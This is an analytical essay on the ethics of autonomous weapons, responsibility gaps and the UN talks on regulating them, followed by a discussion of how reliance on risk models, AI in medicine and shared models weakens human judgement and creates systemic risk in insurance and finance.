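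Nobody has that complaint about G. Half the population ends up with no risk and the other half with half its original risk. Compared with E, G makes 10 million people safer and nobody less safe. H would be fairer than G because it spreads the same total risk equally, but using robots cannot achieve anything like H, because it takes B's soldiers off the battlefield while A's civilians have to stay there.

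Robots therefore resemble G if they make A's civilians safer than they would be in a war against human soldiers, and F if they put those civilians in more danger. Simpson and Müller use a dam to explain why the right comparison is with a war fought by human soldiers rather than with everyday life. A dam exposes villagers to a new risk, that it will collapse, but they still benefit if they are less likely to drown than they were when the river flooded naturally.

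This gives two conditions for using an autonomous weapon. Let r1 be the civilians' risk of being unjustly killed by an all-human force, and r2 their risk from a force that includes autonomous weapons.

- The robots must make civilians safer, so r2 must be less than r1.
- The risk r2 must also be as low as is technologically feasible, and engineers who can build a robot that never attacks the wrong person must do so.

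Simpson and Müller think that some robots will pass, most easily in the air, under water, in space and on nearly uninhabited land. In 2015 they also thought it feasible that within a decade robots could tell armoured vehicles and artillery from unarmoured vehicles by their heat and shape. Such robots could then patrol the border of eastern Ukraine and attack Russian armour crossing it.

The dam comparison is weaker than it looks because no one chose the floods, whereas B chooses to wage the war and so creates both risks. If B is the aggressor, A's civilians can object to B's soldiers and robots alike, and they benefit from the robots only as the lesser of two wrongs. Simpson and Müller can accept this, because they present their conditions as necessary but not sufficient for the just use of robots.

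The demand for the lowest feasible risk also needs more detail. An army can nearly always make a robot safer by programming it to hold its fire in more of the doubtful cases. The safest robot would never fire at all, so somebody has to decide how much military usefulness to give up for safety. Read strictly, the condition could rule out full autonomy. If civilians would be safer with a person checking each target, a robot that attacks without that check is not as safe as technology allows.

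### Who measures the two risks?

Simpson and Müller leave open whether robots would be safer for civilians. They report that the roboticist Ronald Arkin expects them to be and that the computer scientist Noel Sharkey expects the opposite. Simpson and Müller assign the testing to public authorities, but the state that licenses the weapon is usually the state that wants to use it. The civilians at risk live in another country and cannot vote in the state that licenses the weapon.

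Even the risk from weapons already in use is hard to establish. Ord (2014), in *Drones, counterfactuals, and equilibria*, cites two counts of civilian deaths from American drone strikes in Pakistan up to early 2014. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted 416 to 951, and the New America Foundation counted 258 to 307. Ord warns that both may be far too low.

The result of the comparison with soldiers can depend on which count is used. Ord also cites the political scientist Avery Plaw's figures for Pakistan between 2004 and 2010, in which drones killed 17 intended targets for each civilian, Pakistan's special forces killed 4 and its army killed 3. These figures would make drones by far the safest. But the Bureau's totals imply only about three to five other deaths for each civilian killed by drones, which is no better than the ground forces. The figures do not settle how autonomous weapons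 would perform, because the periods differ and a human operator authorised each drone strike. They do show that two careful observers could disagree about whether a weapon had passed.

Testing before deployment gives only limited assurance. To be 95% confident that a robot attacks the wrong target less than once in 100 attacks, testers would need about 300 realistic trials without a mistake. The result would hold only for conditions like those in the trials. Simpson and Müller expect enemies to learn quickly which camouflage works and to use human shields, so a robot's error rate in war may soon be quite different from the one the authorities approved.

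The problem with Mefloquine arises again after deployment, because nobody can tell from a single killing whether the robot is within its tolerance level. Suppose a robot with a permitted rate of 1 in 100 has attacked 300 combatants and 5 non-combatants. That is two more non-combatants than the standard allows, but a robot that met the standard exactly would do at least this badly about 18% of the time by chance. A careless commander could plausibly call each of the five deaths a permitted malfunction. The division of duties therefore works only if the army records every attack and someone outside the army can examine the records.

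Even a low error rate would not be enough, because the conditions concern each civilian's risk, which also depends on how often the robots attack. Suppose soldiers would have killed 300 enemy fighters and 100 civilians in a campaign. Robots that kill one civilian for every 17 fighters could kill 1,700 fighters before killing 100 civilians. But if robots are so cheap and safe to use that the army goes after 3,000 fighters, civilians are in more danger than they would have been with soldiers, although each attack is much more precise.

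### Cheaper wars

Robots may also change how many wars there are. Toby Ord examined this possibility for armed drones in a draft paper and said much of the argument also applies to fully autonomous systems. The draft gives his affiliation as the Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, and the Future of Humanity Institute archive lists it among papers from FHI's website.

Ord argues that the effect of drones depends on what they replace. If they replace high-altitude bombers, they probably spare civilians, because an army can risk flying a cheap, unmanned aircraft closer to its target. If they replace troops on the ground, they may do more harm, although Plaw's figures suggested otherwise. A ban on all drones could therefore lead to more bombing. Ord suggests that a treaty against aerial bombing, or one against using drones for targeted killing, might do more good. The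 same reasoning applies to Simpson and Müller's comparison with an all-human force. If an army's robots replace remotely piloted drones, they should be safer than those drones, not just safer than infantry.

Ord's other argument is that drones will lead countries to enter more wars on average. Drones save lives on the side that uses them, and probably money, so voters and governments become less reluctant to fight. Ord thinks the extra wars might cancel out the benefits of drones, but he also says that the fall in deaths on the deploying side is itself good and that some wars might be good ones to join. He mentions an intervention to stop the genocide in Rwanda as a possible example, without deciding whether any war is right. He adds that the fall in deaths and spending may be temporary, since enemies will get drones too.

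Ord adds that the argument applies to far more than drones. Ambulances and blood transfusions also reduce the human toll of war, so they have probably led to more wars. He doesn't mean this as a reason to reject the argument. He thinks people look for hidden harms in technologies that seem sinister but overlook them in ones that seem benign.

Economists could help estimate the effect by working out how much the number of wars rises when their cost falls. Ord had no estimate, and said that he and others might have almost no idea of the overall consequences. Lin-Greenberg notes in *Remote Controlled Restraint* (2019) that many scholars and policymakers share the fear that less costly weapons will make states use force more often.

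Simpson and Müller's first condition has to cover B's decision to go to war as well as its conduct once the war has begun. If B uses robots to attack a country it would have left alone had it needed to send soldiers, the robots make civilians there less safe, because they would otherwise have been at peace. This puts them in the position of the unlucky million under policy F. Simpson and Müller refuse to rely on total deaths, so the condition would not be met just because robots reduced civilian deaths overall. Robots could do that even if they caused some extra wars. If they cut the risk to civilians in each war by 40%, the number of similar wars would have to rise by two-thirds before as many civilians died as without robots.

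Simpson and Müller call it a serious objection that robots could make war too easy to start, but they don't answer it. This is the biggest weakness in the case for deployment. Tests before deployment can show whether a robot recognises a tank, but not which wars a government will start because it has such robots.

### Being killed by a machine

Even if robots made every civilian and soldier safer, some people would still find it horrible for a machine to choose whom to kill. Simpson and Müller consider that people might therefore prefer a higher risk of death at human hands. But they doubt that the horror will last. They expect people to get used to the robots, just as shoppers who were at first reluctant to use self-checkout machines soon got used to them.

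Simpson and Müller give a similar reply to the charge that killing people with robots disrespects them. Sparrow bases this charge on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that whatever we intentionally do to another person, even in war, must be aimed at that person as a subject. Simpson and Müller answer that what counts as disrespectful depends partly on convention. Artillery kills many people at a distance, and hardly anyone now thinks it more disrespectful than fighting face to face.

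Skerker and colleagues offer a version of the objection that would still hold once people were used to autonomous weapons. They suggest that soldiers on opposing sides of a war have a kind of contract. Each gives up the right not to be attacked, but only to opponents who can weigh moral reasons and understand what a human life is worth. A machine cannot understand what a life is worth, because it has no projects of its own and no sense of its own mortality. A commander who sends a robot to choose which soldiers to kill therefore breaks the contract and wrongs those soldiers, even if fewer die as a result.

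Skerker and colleagues acknowledge that the contract is disputed. It assumes that soldiers on both sides have an equal right to kill each other, but many recent writers on just war deny this right to soldiers fighting for an unjust cause. It is also unclear why soldiers would agree to these terms. A conscript might well choose to face a robot with a 2% chance of killing him rather than a human enemy with a 5% chance. Leveringhaus, who finds the question of dignity hard to settle, notes that soldiers in combat have no claim against being deliberately attacked, and that states already use them as instruments.

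Simpson and Müller could also reply that the commander still does the killing, because people have set the robot's goals. This is convincing for a robot that hunts tanks in a small area for an hour, since the commander has decided nearly everything that matters. It is much less convincing for a robot that picks out individual people across a province for a month. The objection from the contract is therefore strongest against robots that target people, and weakest in the cases Simpson and Müller think easiest to justify.

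### Does it matter if nobody is to blame?

Some philosophers think that others in the debate worry too much about responsibility gaps. Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), challenges the pessimists to show that such gaps arise and that they would be bad if they did. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (2025), replies that the second challenge makes no sense. To call something a gap is to say that something is missing that ought to be there, so a responsibility gap that bothers nobody is as absurd as a calamity that bothers nobody.

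Champagne's reply depends too much on the word. At most it shows that Königs should call these cases something else, which leaves open what is lost when nobody is to blame. In the case of the family in the van, if everyone involved did their duty, punishing someone would be unjust, and the lack of a culprit is not a further harm. The relatives may still need to know what happened, and they may need money and a reason to believe that the army will try to prevent another such death.

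None of these depends on finding someone who deserves blame. Leveringhaus gives the example of Robert Bales, an American staff sergeant who left his base in Afghanistan without permission and was later charged with murdering 17 civilians. The United States paid compensation to the victims' families, although Bales had acted outside the chain of command. A state can also pay compensation when a robot kills someone by mistake. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, likewise treat the lack of a culpable person as only one of several problems that make up the gap. A gap in blame can be harmless if the state explains the death and compensates the relatives, who have good reason to complain if it does neither.

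Makers of autonomous weapons have little incentive to do better than the standard if they face no penalty for the failures it permits. Simpson and Müller suggest in a footnote that the law might reasonably be stricter than morality and allow no failures, because this could do much to reduce unjust deaths. A manufacturer could then owe damages for a death it was not to blame for.

### From the battlefield to the clinic and the bank

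Since the tolerance level comes from bridges and drugs, it should suit civilian decisions at least as well as weapons. It fits medicine well because hospitals can usually find out later whether a diagnosis was right, so they can compare software with doctors directly. Patients can also agree to the software's use and stand to gain from it, unlike civilians in a war zone.

The distinction between policies F and G also applies here. Suppose 10,000 people have a tumour, of whom 9,000 are over 40. Doctors reading their scans miss 10% of the tumours in both age groups, or 1,000 in all. Software misses only 5% in the older group but 20% in the younger one, for a total of 450 + 200 = 650 missed tumours. Handing all the scans to the software would prevent 350 missed diagnoses, but it would double the risk of a missed tumour for younger patients, just as policy F raises the risk for an unlucky minority.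 A hospital that looked only at the software's overall accuracy would overlook a better option. Using the software only for patients over 40 would reduce the total to 450 + 100 = 550 without making anyone worse off than before.

The tolerance level is harder to apply to lending. A lender has no repayment records for the people it refused, so it cannot calculate how often its software or its loan officers refuse someone wrongly. Even if errors like the merged credit record were rare enough to fall within the tolerance level, the bank would still owe the applicant an explanation and a new decision, because a refusal, unlike a death, can be corrected.

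The schema is useful for deciding how many accidents a society should accept, but it is less suited to discrimination, because unfair treatment is more than an accident. A tolerance level permits a certain rate of failure on the understanding that engineers could not reasonably prevent it. If a bank's software refuses some applicants because of their race, the bank cannot defend this by pointing out that it happens to only 1 in 1,000. It would have to look for the cause and remove it.

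### Commanders who rely on AI agents

In 2015 Simpson and Müller considered robots with fixed goals. They suggested that when a system begins to choose its own goals, its operators no longer have enough control to be held responsible. Newer systems make it harder to distinguish fixed goals from chosen ones. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, considers agents built on language models, which take a goal in plain words, break it into steps, and use other tools to carry them out. An American defence strategy of January 2026 calls for developing such agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to attacking targets.

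Davidovic imagines a commander who tells an AI agent that there may be a hostage in one of several trucks and asks it to find out which. The agent chooses which cameras and sensors to use, which conflicting reports to rely on, and when it has enough evidence. It then gives the commander a probable answer with its reasoning. This is formally decision support, because the commander still makes the final decision. But the agent has already selected and interpreted all the evidence, and Davidovic argues that human judgement therefore has no real effect at that stage.

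If Davidovic is right, commanders will find it very hard to carry out their duty in Simpson and Müller's scheme, which is to use a weapon only in the conditions for which the authorities licensed it. They can check this fairly easily if the conditions are a place, a time and a type of vehicle, but it is much harder if an agent has changed its plan several times and they know the conditions only from the agent's own account. The authorities also have a problem, because they license a type of weapon, and an agent that remembers past missions may no longer behave like the one they tested.

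Davidovic concludes that armies cannot justifiably use some of these agents in decisions about killing for the foreseeable future. The paper relies on proposed uses and on how such agents generally work, and Davidovic says it is unclear how far armies have got with them. It also doesn't show that the agents would make more mistakes than overworked human analysts. Simpson and Müller could therefore reply that a safer agent is permissible even if the commander adds little. But they could then no longer count the commander as a safeguard, and the whole burden would fall on the engineers and the authorities.

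### The UN talks

Governments have been discussing rules for autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. A group of experts from the member states drafted a text, and the December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), resembles Simpson and Müller's division of duties. States would test the weapons in realistic simulations, review whether they are legal, train the people who use them, and investigate incidents that may have broken the law of war. Commanders would limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. The draft rejects Sparrow's gap, at least as a matter of law, because it states that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines".

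Like Simpson and Müller, the experts chose to regulate most of these weapons rather than ban them all, but they set a different standard. The draft prohibits using a weapon if nobody can anticipate and limit the effects of its attacks as the law of war requires. It sets no failure rate and requires no comparison with human soldiers. A robot that killed fewer civilians than soldiers do might pass Simpson and Müller's test and still be illegal under the draft, if nobody could foresee the effects of its attacks. The International Committee of the Red Cross (2026) singled out this prohibition when commenting on a later version, from July 2026, which also required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had asked for some of these qualities in software that takes over human roles.

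The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair's remarks in a United Nations transcript. That consensus did not extend to the legal force of the report's wording. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey said that the references to human judgement and control create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon. It also opposed using the work as a basis for a binding treaty.

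In October, Elmer Schialer of Peru, the diplomat due to chair the relevant committee, proposed that states negotiate a treaty and complete a draft by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). At the conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November, governments agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that about 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

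The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. According to the report carried by ABC News, activists say armed drones that can strike targets independently are already used in a few conflict zones, though not yet widely. The existing law of war applies to these weapons but sets no failure rate for them, so for now each government that buys them decides how reliable they have to be.

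## How reliance on models weakens human judgement

A commander who relies on an AI agent's account of a battle may be unable to tell when that account is wrong. The insurer Amlin had a similar worry about its industry's risk models. The main result of its project with FHI was the Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party's November 2015 white paper, *Systemic Risk of Modelling in Insurance*. Six of the paper's 30 contributors came from Oxford and five worked for firms that sell the models. Sandberg, one of the six, believes the project was the Oxford philosophy department's first collaboration with industry. He also calls it "not a natural fit" for FHI, which later handed the research on to a collaboration with the Institute for New Economic Thinking at Oxford (INET Oxford).

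The white paper describes two dangers. People who rely on a model can lose the ability to notice its mistakes, and an industry that relies on one model can make the same mistake everywhere at once. The paper is a framework that experts based on their own experience and on research in psychology, finance and engineering. It is not an experiment and doesn't measure how often insurers run into either problem.

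### What a catastrophe model does

An insurer that covers houses against hurricanes uses a catastrophe model to set its prices, because severe hurricanes are too rare for it to rely on past claims alone. Staff enter each building's address, sum insured and deductible (the part of a loss that the owner bears). The model contains its makers' estimates of how often storms of each strength will strike each place and how much damage they do to different kinds of building. It then simulates thousands of possible years and adds up the losses in each.

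Suppose a model simulates 10,000 years for one insurer. The losses average £4 million a year and exceed £90 million in 50 of the years. The insurer then needs at least £4 million a year in premiums to cover its claims, and £90 million is its "1 in 200" loss, the amount its losses should exceed in only 0.5% of years.

Underwriters, who decide which risks to accept and at what price, act on these figures, as do brokers, actuaries and the regulators who check that the insurer holds enough capital. Few of them built the model, since many insurers license one from an outside firm.

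Catastrophe models let insurers compare very different risks consistently, and the working party credits them with making insurance cheaper. But they omit some kinds of loss. In 2011, Thailand's heaviest floods in 50 years hit industrial estates built on former rice fields. The country made a quarter of the world's hard drives, and businesses elsewhere lost money when their suppliers stopped production. The models did not count such losses. The insurance market Lloyd's estimated its own bill for the floods at £1.4 billion. Underwriters can allow for what a model omits if they remember the omission, so it matters whether using the model makes them more likely to forget.

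### The autopilot problem

The autopilot problem arises when an automatic system takes over a task and the person who used to do it only oversees it. The white paper's example is Air France Flight 447, whose autopilot suddenly disengaged over the Atlantic in 2009. The pilots had not been flying the plane, so they had to work out what had gone wrong while trying to correct it. They failed, and all 228 people on board died.

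People lose a skill unless they practise it and quickly find out whether they were right. The loss can take a generation to show. Pilots who learned to fly before autopilots became common can fall back on their old skills, but their successors may never acquire them. An insurer might likewise seem safe for years because its senior underwriters can still spot a bad estimate, then lose that protection when they retire.

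People become less attentive when checking a model's output rarely turns up an error. If a model goes badly wrong on one policy in 500 and a proper check takes 20 minutes, an underwriter who checks every policy will spend about 167 hours for each error found. *Don't trust the autopilot*, an article by the insurer MS Amlin (formerly Amlin), adds that people feel more comfortable with a precise figure even when they know the precision is false.

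Insurance experts also get unusually poor feedback. Suppose a model puts the yearly chance of a flood at 1 in 100, and an underwriter correctly believes it is 1 in 50. She charges more than her competitors and loses business to them. There is an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) that no flood comes in the next ten years, and she will then look too cautious. If the model had been right, that chance would have been 90%, so ten years without a flood would do little to show who was right. Sandberg (2015), in *All models are wrong, some are useful*, warns that a successful career in predicting risk may be just good luck in avoiding rare disasters.

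This makes it personally risky to overrule the model, as it was for the loan officer who approved an application that the bank's software had refused. According to MS Amlin, underwriters see departing from the model as a serious threat to their reputation. An underwriter who follows the model and is caught out by a flood has probably made the same mistake as her competitors, but one who departs from it and is wrong has made the mistake alone. Her managers also have a reason to trust the model, because the company has spent a lot of money on it. The working party compares this to the saying that nobody ever got fired for buying IBM.

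Faster software can weaken human judgement further. A chief underwriting officer might get a quarterly report in which the head of pricing comments on what the analysis leaves out. If the officer can call up the same figures every day, that commentary disappears. The working party thinks daily figures are fine for monitoring but unsuitable for strategic decisions.

Flight 447 is an imperfect comparison for insurance, because the pilots had minutes and an underwriter can usually take another day over a policy. Lapses of attention should therefore matter less in insurance than in flying, and the slow loss of skill should matter more. MS Amlin also blames the autopilot problem for part of the collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers in 2008. That claim is harder to establish, because bankers had financial reasons to accept flattering estimates even if they had kept their skills.

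### Biased error-checking

Several cognitive biases make it harder to question a model. One is anchoring, in which people's estimates stay close to a number they have already seen. In an experiment that the working party describes, people wrote down the last two digits of their social security number and said whether they would pay that many dollars for an item. When they later bid for it, those with higher numbers offered 60% to 120% more than those with lower ones. An underwriter who sees the model's price first may also find it hard to form an independent view. Because of another bias, the bystander effect, an employee who notices that the company is misusing its model may assume that a colleague would have spoken up if the problem were real.

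Some biases lead people to trust a model less. The working party hypothesises that underwriters who suffered losses from Hurricane Katrina are warier of wind damage than younger colleagues with the same data.

*Biased error search as a risk of modelling in insurance*, by the FHI researchers Beckstead, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), examines a bias in how people look for errors. People tend to check a result when it surprises them and accept it when it looks right. Suppose an insurer has 100 portfolios, each with a true 1-in-200 loss of £50 million, but its staff expect about £40 million. Errors make the model's figure £20 million too high for ten portfolios and £20 million too low for another ten. The staff investigate and correct the ten results of £70 million, but accept the ten results of £30 million as close enough. Every correction is justified, but together they lower the average estimate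 from the correct £50 million to £48 million.

Physicists have made the same mistake. The working party quotes Richard Feynman's account of how they measured the electron's charge after Robert Millikan, whose value was slightly too low. Later results rose gradually instead of moving straight to the right value, because researchers looked for errors in results far above Millikan's and checked results close to it less carefully.

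People in finance may also want a model to give a particular answer. In 2012, a spreadsheet error at JP Morgan halved a measure of volatility, which lowered the bank's estimate of its risk. The division involved was under great pressure to adopt a new model that was expected to give a lower estimate.

Looking for errors where one expects them is still a sensible use of limited time. The working party thinks this approach finds more errors in total than an unbiased search would, but fewer unexpected ones. It does not know how large this trade-off is.

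### Do doctors lose their skill?

Medicine is a better test of the autopilot problem than insurance, because researchers can count what doctors find with and without software. Much of the evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious areas on the screen as the doctor looks.

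A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology* examined 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres introduced AI in late 2021, but the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared 795 unaided procedures from the three months before the change with 648 from the three months after. The share of procedures in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

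The result is suggestive, but other explanations remain. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that it is unclear whether patients were assigned to unaided procedures at random once AI was available. The study also did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they may have started to rush for some other reason. The later group included more men, but this cannot explain the fall, because men are more likely to have adenomas. The average number of advanced adenomas found per procedure hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), but these were too rare to support much of a conclusion. A review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found no other direct evidence that AI had weakened doctors' unaided performance.

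A later Norwegian trial did not find the effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The researchers counted the procedures in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
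|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse in the last phase than in the first. The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while the software was on, but there is no clear sign that they learned anything lasting from it.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some procedures during the months when researchers measured them without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it completely. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Their trial also can't rule out a sizeable loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland.

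There is good evidence that AI helps doctors while they are using it. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of breast screening with about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and gave no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance.

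These trials measure how well doctors and software do together, so they can't show what happens to doctors' own skill. If AI raises detection by 8 percentage points when it is on and lowers it by 6 when it is off, a hospital's overall detection rate rises if it uses AI in more than about 43% of its colonoscopies. This threshold is rough because the two figures come from different patients. Budzyń and colleagues also raise the possibility that the trials exaggerate the benefit. If doctors who have got used to AI do worse without it, comparing their aided and unaided procedures makes the software look better than it is.

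The calculation also leaves out whether doctors notice when the software is on and wrong, which is the most important part of the autopilot problem. In one experiment that Zhou cites, doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when AI was marking polyps. This could mean they were searching efficiently or had stopped looking elsewhere. *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging* warns that while some doctors accept bad alerts uncritically, others dismiss valid ones.

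Relying on models may put underwriters' judgement at greater risk than doctors', because underwriters can wait much longer to learn whether they were right. A doctor can soon find out from a laboratory test whether a polyp was an adenoma, but the flood that would test an underwriter's estimate may not come until after the underwriter has retired.

### One model, one mistake

The other danger is systemic risk, which no single insurer can see by examining its own staff. The working party defines it as "risk that happens in a system because of the way its parts interact". Suppose five insurers each depend on a model with a 1 in 20 chance of containing a flaw serious enough to ruin them.

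| | Each has its own model | All share one model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given insurer fails | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| Expected number of failures | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Chance that all five fail | 1 in 3.2 million | 1 in 20 |

Sharing the model does not make any single insurer more likely to fail, but it makes all five fail together. The remaining insurers can take on the customers of one that fails, but none would be left to do this if all five failed.

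Something like this happened to mortgage securities, which entitle investors to a share of homeowners' repayments. Credit rating agencies had made one family of models the standard way to value them. When American house prices fell in 2007 and 2008, far more borrowers defaulted than the models allowed for. "The whole market went at the same time", Crozet, an Amlin executive, told Leader's Edge (2015). The losses then damaged the economy, which made the models' error even larger. The models' optimistic ratings had also encouraged the lending that inflated the bubble.

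Insurers have good reasons to use the same model. Building one is so expensive that only three firms sold them on a significant scale, according to INET Oxford's *Preventing insurance industry bankruptcy cascade requires more diverse risk models*. Regulators also more readily accept a model they already know. Prudent diversification can make companies more alike too. The working party cites work by the scientist Robert May and colleagues on banks that each spread their money over many kinds of asset. Each bank became safer, but they all held much the same assets, so a single shock could make them all fail at once. The working party did not know how far this applied to insurers.

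A shared model can still be the better choice if it is good enough. If the best model on the market has only a 1 in 50 chance of a ruinous flaw, the expected number of failures among the five insurers drops from 0.25 to 0.1. But the chance that all five fail is 1 in 50, far higher than with separate models. Whether sharing a model is better depends on how much worse it is for five insurers to fail together than at different times.

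Researchers at INET Oxford tried to measure the benefit of diversity in risk models by simulating a market of catastrophe insurers. According to Oxford Mathematics, they ran the simulation 400 times in each of four scenarios, starting with one in which every firm used the same model. INET Oxford reports that with four models in use instead of one, uninsured risk halved, 20% more firms survived and the capital available for new business rose by 50%. A simulation that FHI built for the Amlin project also favoured diversity. The simulated firms follow rules that the researchers chose, so these results are better evidence for the argument about shared errors than for how a real market would behave.

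Using several models protects a market only if they make errors in different places. Engineers have tried to make software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and deciding the output by majority vote, but the working party notes that the teams made similar mistakes in the same places. Catastrophe models can also share errors if their makers all learn from the same few historical storms.

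Different language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models guessing at random among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A bank that buys a second opinion from another company's model may therefore get much less protection than it expects, and the problem could grow as models improve.

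A second model can still be useful. Agarwal and colleagues tested models on mortgage applications, and the models' decisions differed enough that comparing them would have given a bank reason to investigate.

### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

A decision-maker can try to allow for flaws that nobody has found. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to do this when a report says that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. All three worked at FHI. They point out that the report really gives the probability of the catastrophe if its own argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then:

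P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. Suppose a report puts the risk at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed. If the argument is flawed, suppose the risk is 1 in 10,000.

- If the argument is sound, it contributes about 1 in a billion.
- The possibility of a flaw contributes 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 10 million.

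The total risk is about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the stated risk. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so refining the original calculation would barely change the total. If the stated risk had been 1 in a trillion, the total would still be about 1 in 10 million. Ord and colleagues' own example uses 1 in 1,000 for both unknown figures, which gives about 1 in a million.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw in an argument is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because the physics of his time did not include radioactivity, which helps to keep the planet hot. The designers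 of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

Ord and colleagues apply the formula to particle accelerators, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. One safety analysis put the risk from an American accelerator below 2 in a billion per year, but its argument had about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one. The accelerator had run for five years when Max Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in the analysis. It relied partly on the fact that the Earth had survived so far, but nobody would be around to notice if it hadn't. A flaw in a safety argument doesn't mean that the danger is real, and when they corrected this one, they put the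 risk even lower, below 1 in a trillion per year.

One objection is that a flaw could just as easily mean the true risk is lower than stated. Ord and colleagues accept this in general, but when the stated risk is close to zero, almost any correction will raise it. Another objection is that the formula would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out.

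The main difficulty is that people rarely have a good way to estimate P(X|not A), the risk if the argument fails. If it is 1 in 10 in the example above, the total risk becomes 1 in 10,000. If it is 1 in a million, the total is only 2 in a billion. The formula is a strong reason to distrust a tiny stated risk, but people often can't use it to calculate a better figure.

A small chance of a flaw also matters less for the ordinary risks that insurers handle. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw that raises a 0.5% risk to 5% changes the total from 0.5% to only 0.5045%. The chance has to be much larger to matter. A 10% chance of the same flaw raises the total to 0.95%, so the "1 in 200" loss is closer to a 1 in 100 loss.

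The working party uses nuclear power as an example of how model error could exceed the stated risk. A report on advanced reactor designs put the chance of a reactor meltdown at around 1 in a million per year, but three major accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years suggest a rate of 2 in 10,000. The comparison is a little unfair because the accidents happened in older reactors.

A second safety argument for the same conclusion can reduce the danger if it is independent of the first. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. But if a tenth of the flaws in the first argument also affect the second, that chance rises to about 1 in 10,000. Shared mistakes weaken a second catastrophe model in the same way.

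### The scorecard and the remedies

The white paper includes a scorecard that companies can use to look for weaknesses in how they use models. A company scores itself from 0 to 5 on ten factors, multiplies each score by a weight and divides the sum by five, so the worst possible total is 100. The heaviest weights, 14 each, go to diversity of models, diversity of insured risks and market competition. The autopilot problem has a weight of 10, and biased error-checking has a weight of 7. In an invented example, a company's total improves from 61.6 to 57.8 in a year because new models have come onto the market, although its risks have become more concentrated.

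The working party estimated the weights from experts' opinions, FHI's simulation and a pilot study of bias among underwriters, because too few failures of this kind are on record to calculate them from experience. It warns regulators against using the score and companies against comparing theirs, because people would soon learn to improve their scores without reducing the risk.

The scorecard also measures some things poorly. It rates diversity by how evenly a company spreads its reliance over different models. A company that uses one model five times as much as each of two others gets 0.72 out of 1, and one that uses all three equally gets 1, even if the three models share the same errors or every competitor uses the same three. For the autopilot problem, the scorecard measures the share of key figures that arrive too often for anyone to review. This is easy to count, but it doesn't show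 whether underwriters could still estimate a risk without the model, a question the working party raises elsewhere in the paper but leaves out of the score.

The remedies are more convincing than the score. An insurer can draw up disaster scenarios without the model, for instance by adding up everything it insures in one district and asking what would happen if all of it were destroyed. A model may show little risk there because it assigns such a disaster a very low probability, while the total shows that the company would not survive one. The company can also look for the mildest event that would ruin it. Neither exercise depends on getting a small probability right, so both are useful against the errors that Ord and colleagues describe.

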